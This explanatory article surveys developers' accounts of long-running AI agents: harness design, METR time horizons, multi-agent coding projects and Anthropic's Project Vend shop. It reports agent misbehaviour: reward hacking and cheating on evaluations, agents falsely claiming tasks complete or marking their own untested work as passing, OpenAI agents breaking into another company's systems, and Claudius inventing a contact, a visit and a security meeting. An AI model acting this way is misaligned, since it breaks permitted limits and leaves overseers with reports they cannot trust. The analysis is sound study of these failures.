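# Operational lessons from deploying long-running AI models, as reported by developers

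## What long-running models are and how developers report on them

A long-running model, also called a "long-horizon model", is an AI model that works on one task for hours, days or weeks with little human input. Some are trained for long tasks, and others are general models that can work for longer because engineers have improved the software around them. Since 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have used such models to write software, do research and run a small shop, and have published accounts of what went wrong and what they changed. Most of what outsiders know about long runs comes from these accounts, in which companies are usually describing their own products.

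### A week-long coding task

Suppose a company asks a model to move its billing program from an old programming language to a new one, which is about a week's work. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs tools to do this job. An *agent* is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Anthropic uses much the same definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one.

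The *harness* is the software that runs this loop. It gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and sets limits, such as requiring a person's approval for certain commands. The same model in a different harness makes a rather different agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that every harness is built on assumptions about what the model cannot do on its own, which become outdated as models improve.

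By Monday evening the agent has read hundreds of files and test results, and it is running out of *context window*, the amount of text a model can process at once. A week of work overflows the window many times. One remedy is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the earlier work with a summary and the agent continues from that. If the summary leaves out Monday's instruction not to touch the customer database, the model has no record of it on Tuesday unless the harness keeps a copy elsewhere. Another remedy is to start a fresh session. The new session begins with no memory of the last one, as Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) explains, so it depends on whatever notes the last session left.

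The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and results in one run, here from Monday morning to the finished program. It includes the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes out before or between its actions. Reading the trajectory can settle questions that checking single commands cannot. For example, an agent that deletes a test file may be tidying up or hiding a failure, and a reader can tell which only from the surrounding steps. Developers increasingly have a *monitor*, usually another model, read the trajectory and raise an alert or pause the run if needed.

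A careful company would also put the agent in a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what it can reach. The sandbox might contain a copy of the billing program but no customer records, and it might have no internet connection. Anything the agent does outside what the user or developer permitted is an *unauthorised action*. Uploading the code to a public site would be unauthorised even if the agent did it only to finish the job.

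*Internal deployment* is when an AI developer's own staff use its model, often before any public release. Many of the failures in the later sections happened during internal deployment or in a developer's own tests, because the newest models first work on long tasks there.

Developers train these models with *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards what scored well. RL works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to RL for that reason. A checkable score also encourages *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, an agent that copies the expected test answers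 into the billing program passes every test without building a working program.

### How long runs last

In everyday use, most runs are very short. Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns look like long-running work. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

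Developers' own demonstrations run longer. In a March 2026 post on harness design, Anthropic described coding sessions that ran for several hours without human help. First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents* reports that one of them, which produced a tool for making retro games, lasted six hours. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), its July post about pausing a long-running research model, OpenAI describes actions that unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", but it doesn't say how many runs lasted that long.

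In the newest figures, for October 2026, OpenAI's agents do 5.7 eight-hour "workdays" per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These add up to about 46 hours, which is possible only because agents run in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least sixteen. The figures don't measure how long individual runs lasted.

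### The 50% time horizon

A different number dominates public discussion of long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports for each model a *50% time horizon*: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

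p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the horizon, and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, whatever b is.

METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

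The suite has too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. METR (2026) enlarged it in January, but that only raised the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. When a model passes nearly every task, there are also few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The Mythos figure is best read as a lower bound.

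METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

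The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Reward hacking also makes the scores less certain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs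 in which the model had cheated.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and METR rejects the common reading that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can run for 12 hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. At four times human speed, an agent takes three hours to finish a task that takes a person 12. An agent can also run for a long time on a task that needs very little human work, such as watching a computing job over a three-day weekend. Many small tasks don't add up to a long one either. In METR's example, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

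A time horizon also depends on which human the model is compared with. METR means a new hire or contractor who has never seen the project, and its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, with success criteria that a computer can check. In-house figures look less impressive. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. A model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed on well over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents do in real work. He has a point about the level of performance, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also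 found that none of six models met the employee standard of Epoch AI, a research institute, on the institute's own work tasks. Growth rates are harder to compare, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. For the billing program, a horizon of 12 or 16 hours is weak evidence that the agent will get to the end of the week.

### Why length and scale matter

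When METR introduced the measure, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it remarked that agents seem to fail more from difficulty in stringing actions together than from lack of the skill for any one step. Simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. Say the agent gets each step right with probability 99.9%, the steps are independent, and the job needs 1,000 of them. The chance that all go right is

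0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. Over 10,000 steps it is less than one in 20,000. To bring the 1,000-step job up to 90%, the agent would need 99.99% at each step, a tenth of the error rate.

Scale works in a similar way across runs. Take a serious fault that occurs in one run in 10,000. A developer who tries 1,000 runs before release has only about a 10% chance of seeing it even once. After release, over 100,000 runs, the expected number is

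100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

so a fault that testing would probably miss turns up about ten times in use.

Real steps are not independent, so the chance of success can be higher or lower than this calculation suggests. Agents repair some of their errors. When a program fails to compile, for example, the model can read the error message and rewrite the line. If an agent corrects nine errors in ten, the 37% becomes about 90%. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and this ability to adapt to mistakes.

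Other errors repeat. An agent that misreads the billing rules on Monday may build on that mistake all week, and a second run of the same model may well misread them in the same way. In METR's results, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed in every run on about another third. If each run had been a fair coin toss, all six runs would have succeeded on only one task in 64.

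The error rate can also change during a run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and Anthropic saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window. An error rate measured over the first hour may therefore underestimate the rate on the fifth day.

The expected number of faults across runs is ten whether or not the faults are independent, as long as the rate is right. But because all the agents share one model and often one harness, the faults may cluster, with all ten occurring in a single afternoon when a shared service breaks, after months with none.

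### Four kinds of account

*Engineering posts* come from the people who build harnesses and tools. Anthropic says its engineering blog is for sharing what its engineers learn about building, evaluating and deploying agents at scale. Such posts are usually the best source on how a system works, including details such as which agent passes which file to another. They include little about failure rates, and they also promote products. *Scaling Managed Agents*, for example, opens with an invitation to start using the product.

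*Safety posts* describe unwanted behaviour and the safeguards that followed. They include failures that developers would have little reason to mention in an engineering post, but the developers choose the examples and often do not say how many runs there were in total. OpenAI's July post, for example, describes several failures but does not give the total number of runs.

*Incident reports* reconstruct a single event, with a timeline and causes. The longest ones cover the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI also publishes short "misalignment reports" on its alignment site. dprkay (2026) pointed out one of these to readers of the forum LessWrong in *dprkay's Shortform*. An incident report can describe one event precisely without showing how often similar events went unnoticed.

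*System cards* are documents that developers publish with a new model. They contain more numbers than developers' other reports, and their test results can often be compared with those of earlier models. Most of the results come from before release, so the cards don't cover months of actual use. Some cards include work by outside groups, within limits. For the Claude Opus 5.5 card, METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its capability tests and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment in the summary.

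The main accounts, with METR's measurements beside them, are these:

- March 2025: METR, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*
- June 2025: Anthropic's first account of a model in charge of a small shop
- November 2025: Anthropic, *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*
- February 2026: Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*
- March 2026: Anthropic, *Harness design for long-running application development*
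- June 2026: METR, summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol
- July 2026: OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*
- August 2026: OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident
- September 2026: Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, with the summary by METR
- November 2026: OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, the second report under that title
- November 2026: Kinniment and colleagues, METR's capability update

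## Carrying a software project across many sessions and agents

Porting the billing program takes far more text than one context window holds, so the agent has to resume its own work many times. Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4.5 lose track of its work when engineers ran it in a loop with a one-line request for a clone of the claude.ai website. The agent tried to build the whole application at once and often ran out of context in the middle of a feature. It then started the next session with a half-built feature and no notes, so it guessed at what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application to run again. Compaction did not fix this, because the summaries did not always give clear instructions for what to do next.

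Another failure came later in the project, when a new session looked over the files, saw working features and declared the job finished. Nothing in the code showed what earlier sessions had left undone.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, saw the same behaviour. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking Opus 4.5 to plan a web browser and repeatedly prompting it to continue. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing and often announced success when it was far from succeeding.

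### Notes, feature lists and small commits

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* proposes having the first session prepare the project for all the later ones. Anthropic calls the first session an "initializer agent" and the others "coding agents", but they use the same model and tools and differ only in their opening prompt. The initializer creates a file for progress notes and a script that starts the application. It also sets up a repository in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project, called *commits*.

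Its most important product is a list of features, which expands the user's short request into items someone can check. For the website clone, the list had over 200 entries, such as opening a new chat, typing a question and seeing a reply. Each entry came with steps for testing it and started out marked as failing.

Every later session follows the same routine:

1. Confirm which directory it is working in, since it may edit files only there.
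2. Read the progress notes and the recent commits.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that still fails.
4. Start the application with the script and check that its basic functions work.
5. Build the one chosen feature.
6. Test the feature in a browser, as a user would, and only then mark it as passing.
7. Commit the change with a clear description and add a summary to the progress notes.

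In the billing job, an entry might require that an invoice with two tax rates comes to the same total as in the old program. An agent that opens the list and finds 80 such entries still failing has no reason to conclude that the job is finished. Working on one feature at a time makes it less likely that the context window fills partway through a large feature. The check in step 4 catches damage from the previous session, which adding a new feature would probably make worse. If a change turns out badly, the agent can go back to the last commit that worked.

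The weak point is that the agent marks its own list of features. Without explicit prompting, Claude would change some code, run a few narrow tests and mark a feature as passing when it did not work for a user. Giving Claude a tool to control a browser greatly improved the results, but Claude could not see the browser's own pop-up alerts through the tool, and features that relied on them had more bugs. Anthropic also told the coding agents to change nothing in the list except the pass mark, and strongly warned them against deleting or rewriting tests. It kept the list in JSON, a strict data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it than an ordinary text document. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic staff members, add in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format does not prevent a destructive edit.

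Anthropic's post doesn't report how many of the 200 features worked in the end, or compare the results with, say, a run without the notes. Anthropic presents it as a description of what helped on one kind of project. Other developers have arrived at similar designs, though, which is some evidence that the basic idea is sound. *Long-running Agents*, a practitioner's overview, claims that a developer can build a working version in an evening with a short script and a JSON file, and that most of what the large companies sell is the work of making it recoverable, secure and observable.

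The simplest related method is the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which the developer Geoffrey Huntley introduced in July 2025. A script repeatedly feeds a prompt to a coding agent, and each time a fresh session takes one task from the plan. A Claude Code plugin of the same name instead keeps a single session going with compaction, and the harness sends Claude back to the task when it tries to stop. The loop ends when Claude gives an agreed completion signal or reaches a maximum number of rounds. Both versions combine repeating the prompt, renewing the context and deciding when to stop in one loop, but Prabaker and Wilson treat these as separate choices.

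### A separate agent to judge the work

A feature list is only as reliable as the judgments about which features pass. In its March 2026 post on harness design, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem is worst in visual design, which has no pass-or-fail test, but agents also misjudge work that a computer could check.

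Anthropic's solution was to give the judging to a separate agent, the *evaluator*. This doesn't remove the leniency by itself, because the evaluator is also a language model and tends to be generous towards text and code written by language models. In early runs it would find a real fault, conclude that the fault didn't matter, and approve the work. But engineers found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the building agent critical of its own work. Over several rounds, they read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that differed from theirs, and changed its instructions. Prabaker and Wilson compare the evaluator to someone who can see what is wrong with a painting without being able to paint a better one. They also suggest that it can more easily reject a design that the other agent has already put a lot of work into.

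The first experiments were on web pages. An evaluator opened each page in a browser, scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique for the next attempt. Runs went through 5 to 15 rounds and lasted up to four hours. The scores generally rose, but the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the designs in ways he had not planned. For example, a phrase about museum quality made them more alike.

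For whole applications, Anthropic used three roles, a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It left out most technical detail because a wrong decision would have spread through everything built on it. The generator wrote the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on what would count as done. One sprint, for the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. After each sprint, the evaluator used the running program as a person would and scored it. If any score fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator had to fix the faults.

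Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on the game-making program. The single agent's version looked plausible, but in play mode the characters on the screen did not respond to the keys. In the harness's version, the game was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. Prabaker and Wilson say the full harness run took about six hours and cost about $200. Anthropic says this was over 20 times the cost of the single agent, so the broken version cost less than about $10.

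That comparison is weaker than it looks because it rests on one request with one published run of each kind, and the better result had twenty times the budget and a much more ambitious plan. A single agent with $200 might have discovered that the keys did nothing. The faults that the evaluator caught are better evidence of its value. When the team built a music program with a later harness, the generator tested its own work before handing it over. The evaluator still found that a user could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button turned on and off but recorded nothing. That run took about four hours and cost about $124. It also showed a limit of the method, since Claude can operate a music program but can't hear it, and the people who listened thought the music was poor.

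### Keeping a million lines of code in order

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose notes became a problem as it built an internal product with Codex, the company's coding agent. The team's rule was that no person would write any code. It started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository had about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 *pull requests* (proposed changes to a codebase). The team grew from three engineers to seven, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

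The team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file. The file took up context that the agent needed for the task and the code, and it soon filled with outdated rules that the agent couldn't tell from current ones. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents and points to a folder of longer documents. The repository also holds plans for complex work, with logs of progress and decisions. If the team settles a design question in a chat and nobody records the answer in the repository, the agent can't know it. Another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

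Lopopolo's team also turned many of its rules into automatic checks. For example, parts of the program may depend on each other only in a fixed order, and a check rejects code that breaks this order. The error message includes instructions for fixing the code. This helps work around the limits of a context window, because the agent reads a rule when it breaks it and doesn't have to keep the rule in context from the start of the run.

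Automatic checks did not stop the code from getting worse in other ways. Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including bad ones, so a clumsy solution spreads. The engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up. Later they wrote down their main principles and had background agents look for violations and propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

Codex also reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises until all the reviewers are satisfied. Human review is optional. Anthropic's finding that model reviewers are lenient unless someone tunes them raises doubts about this process, and Lopopolo does not report how many bugs reached users. By the team's own estimate, the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results carry over to other projects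 without similar investment, and does not know whether the design will stay coherent over years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it.

### Hundreds of agents on one web browser

A single agent is slow on a large project, and the obvious remedy is to run more of them. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Cursor tried several designs before finding one that worked.

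At first all the agents had equal status. They chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file, with a lock so that only one agent could change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got through only as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes an agent ten minutes and the agent holds the lock for four of them. Then all the agents combined can finish at most 15 tasks an hour. One agent alone would finish six, so twenty do the work of two and a half.

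Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that a change would fail if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This was more reliable, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent was responsible for the hard parts, and the agents kept working without making progress.

The next version had a planner that set out the work, an executor that assigned tasks to workers and saw the work through, and a judge that decided whether another round was necessary. This solved many of the problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker. When Cursor merged the planner into the executor, the combined agent had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when to finish. Lin reports that it would pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and claim to be done too early. He attributes this to its having too many roles at once.

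In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can pass part of its area to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker takes a single task, works on its own copy of the code, and does not communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner a report of what it did, with any concerns or departures from the plan. To limit drift, the agents rewrite their working notes instead of adding to them, and summarise their work when they run out of context.

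The browser run lasted close to a week and produced over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour. *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I*, an outside commentary, reports 2,000 agents and 30,000 commits, which averages only about 180 commits an hour over seven days.

At such rates, any step that every change must pass through holds up the whole project. Cursor had an *integrator*, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes. At the peak rate of 1,000 commits an hour, it would have had 3.6 seconds for each, and Cursor removed it. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also slowed the work. If one commit in a hundred broke something, something would break every six minutes at the peak rate. In Cursor's runs, many agents rushed to fix the same fault and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to let small errors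 through, expecting other agents to fix them soon, and recommends a final clean-up before release. Lin describes the resulting error rate as small and constant but gives no figure.

Many of the browser's faults came from the instructions. Agents told to implement the official web standards spent effort on features that few sites use. Agents told to build from scratch still used some existing libraries, until the instructions for a later run listed the ones they must not use. Agents also wrote code that ran slowly or used up memory, because the instructions didn't tell them to avoid this. Lin found that prohibitions such as "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish things, and that asking for 20 to 100 tasks produced far more ambitious plans than asking for "many".

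In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post about Cursor's project, the independent developer Willison (2026) recalls predicting only days before that somebody would have built a full web browser mostly with AI by 2029. Cursor's browser was not yet a full browser. Fortune (2026) called the system buggy, incomplete, expensive and not ready for business use. Cursor reports the cost only as "trillions of tokens", the units of text that models process, and not in money. By July, Lin conceded in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software", though he counts it as a successful proof of concept.

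A less famous experiment may be more informative about ordinary work. Cursor's agents moved the company's own editor from one user-interface framework to another in just over three weeks, adding 266,000 lines of code and deleting 193,000. The result passed the automatic tests but still needed careful human review when Lin wrote about it.

Cursor used its newer swarm, from July, to retry a task the old one had struggled with, which was rebuilding the database program SQLite in the language Rust from its documentation alone. The Decoder reports that the new swarm reached 1,000 commits a second, 3,600 times the earlier peak and more than Git could handle. The results suggest that cheaper models can do most of the coding if the strongest models plan it. At Anthropic, merges per day grew more than tenfold, and the version control system, which stores and combines code, became the biggest bottleneck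 in development. Anthropic replaced it with a system that it built in-house in five months.

### The C compiler and the Bun port

Anthropic's C compiler project, from February 2026, used much less organisation. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run, and this one could compile a version of Linux that boots. According to *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I*, 16 copies of Claude worked in parallel, and the software coordinating them was little more than a loop that started an agent and, when it stopped, started another. The agents carried no memory from one session to the next.

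This seems to conflict with Cursor's experience, in which agents without a hierarchy avoided the difficult work. One possible explanation is that a compiler is easier to check. An agent can compile a program, run it and see whether the output is right, so each new session can find the next problem without a planner to point it out. The models may also have differed in ability. The number of agents can't explain the difference, since Cursor's flat design was already failing with twenty. Nobody has published a test of both designs using the same task and model.

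Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, in July 2026, is closer to the billing job. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and had agents port it to Rust. The port came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 50 workflows and one supervising engineer. No one can read nearly 49,000 lines of code a day, so the engineer must have relied mostly on automatic tests and on agents that checked other agents' work. A port is well suited to this because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and any difference in behavior gives someone a specific fault to look for. The agents on Cursor's browser had to work from standards and instructions instead. Line count is also a poor measure of a port, since a good one may well be shorter than the original.

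### Whether to divide the work at all

In 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that developers should avoid dividing a job among several agents. It criticized the common design in which an agent splits a task into parts, starts a subagent on each and combines the results. Cognition reasoned that even a very capable worker does badly without knowing what the job is for, and that an agent given one part of a task has little information about the rest.

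Suppose one subagent converts the billing program's invoices and another converts its payments. The first stores amounts as whole pence and the second as pounds with decimals. Each part passes its own tests, but the combined program reports that a customer who has paid a £50 invoice still owes £4,950. An agent that did both parts in one session would probably have used the same unit for both, because its earlier choice would still have been in its context window.

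Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the opposite choice, in which a lead agent divides a research question among subagents that search at the same time. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because research and coding fail in different ways. Two subagents that read the same article waste some money, but if they make incompatible assumptions in the same program, someone has to find and repair the conflict.

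In November 2025, Anthropic called it an open question whether one general coding agent or several specialised ones would do better across many sessions, though it thought it reasonable to expect that specialists in testing or clean-up would help. The March 2026 harness uses three agents, but only the generator writes the program. The planner and evaluator write specifications and criticism in files that all three can read. Much of Cognition's objection doesn't apply to this design, because it has no parallel builders to make conflicting choices.

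Cursor's swarm is a more direct test, because its workers build in parallel and never talk to each other. They do conflict, so Cognition was right about the problem. Lin accepts "moments of turbulence", when several agents change the same file, and spends extra computing to let them sort it out. Cursor found that the project could still move forward with enough agents to repair the damage and a planner above them to receive their reports.

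Cursor now thinks the main benefit of a swarm comes less from parallel work than from dividing context, The Decoder reports. A single agent on a large project has to keep track of both the overall goal and the current detail, which helps explain why it drifts. A swarm splits these between planners that never write code and workers that never plan, so each has room for its own part. Cognition, by contrast, worries about what a worker doesn't know. Whether that is a worse problem than overloading a single agent depends on how cleanly the job divides. The billing program's twenty separate reports could go to twenty workers, but one agent should decide how to represent money before any of them starts.

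Accounts also differ on whether such systems resemble human organisations. Lin likens his planners and workers to the way some software teams operate. *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I* concludes nearly the opposite from the same browser and from the C compiler, arguing that agents could not maintain coherent human-like roles and became capable in another way. The compiler fits that interpretation better than the browser does.

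### Parts that developers took out again

The *context reset* is the clearest case of a harness part that a newer model made unnecessary. In a reset, the harness clears the whole context window and starts a fresh agent with a written handover. Anthropic needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it rushed to finish as its window filled, even with compaction. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this habit, so the March 2026 harness ran each agent in one continuous session with compaction. Prabaker and Wilson instead report that Opus 4.5 had the habit and Opus 4.6 did not. The two accounts differ even though they come from the same company and concern the same experiments, so a developer would do better to test for the habit than to go by the model's name.

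With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also dropped the sprints. The generator worked coherently for over two hours without anyone dividing the job into features, and the evaluator checked the result at the end instead of after every stage. The evaluator had become unnecessary on tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it still found faults on harder ones. Anthropic kept the planner because without it the generator started building straight away and produced a program with fewer features.

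An Anthropic engineer first tried to simplify the harness by cutting it back radically, but he could not match the earlier results or tell which of the removed parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time and checked the effect each time.

Cursor removed parts of its system mostly for other reasons. Lin took out the integrator because it was a bottleneck, and the shared lock because the agents used it badly. The judge is the only removed part that better models seem to have made redundant. Cursor dropped it after finding that agents followed instructions to completion reasonably well, but Lin reports that agents in the next design claimed completion prematurely. In January 2026, Lin reported that Cursor still needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift. Its runs lasted days or weeks, while the runs in which Anthropic's engineer used no resets lasted a few hours.

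Developers have kept written records each time they simplified their systems. Prabaker and Wilson warn that compaction loses information and that summaries can drift from what happened, so their agents still keep a dated log of what they tried, which bugs the evaluator found and whether the fixes worked. OpenAI later paused a long-running research model partly because of forgotten instructions. Developers also keep adding new parts, such as Anthropic's "dreaming" process, which organises an agent's memory and corrects mistakes in it.

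All these decisions rest on a few long, expensive runs, which engineers judged mainly by the quality of the finished program. Such runs can show that a part no longer improves a typical result, but they are much less likely to show whether it was preventing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

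## Leaving an agent in charge of a small shop

Anthropic's fullest account of an agent working for weeks outside software comes from Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic partnered with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. An agent running a shop can't check its work the way a coding agent can by running its program, and it spends much of its time talking to customers who want lower prices.

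Andon Labs had begun with a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by the company's founders, Backlund and Petersson, describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock the machine. The model searched for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business was closing, and later sent an emergency email protesting fees it was still being charged. Project Vend moved the test to a real fridge with real customers.

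### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, covers the first phase of the experiment, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. A copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. It was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

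Claudius could search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. It kept notes on balances and expected cash flow because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Its email tool could not reach the outside world. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and sent people to restock the fridge.

The shop lost money. Anthropic shows the loss only in a chart of the shop's net value, with no total in the text, but it traces the steepest fall to metal cubes. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up costs, bought a large batch, and sold the cubes for less than it had paid.

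Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online in the US, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

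Claudius gave customers discount codes when they asked, let other people use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who were 99% of the customers, Claudius replied that this was an excellent point. It announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

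Claudius refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances, but it rarely refused customers' requests involving money. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to them.

### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon Simpsons' home address, to sign its contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

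The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned at the meeting that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what set off the confusion or how Claudius recovered. It acknowledges that the set-up was partly deceptive, because Claudius had been told it was using email when its messages went through Slack. One episode can't show how common such confusion is. But the invented meeting is worrying for long runs in general, because an agent that depends on its notes may later read a false entry as fact. A coding agent can at least check its notes against the code.

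### New models, tools and colleagues

In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second post under that title, reported on phase two. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation. It changed most other things:

- Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item.
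- It could use a web browser to compare suppliers, and could collect payment before ordering. A person still had to make the purchases.
- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive.
- A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts.

The business also added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on, although Anthropic concedes that the shop still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

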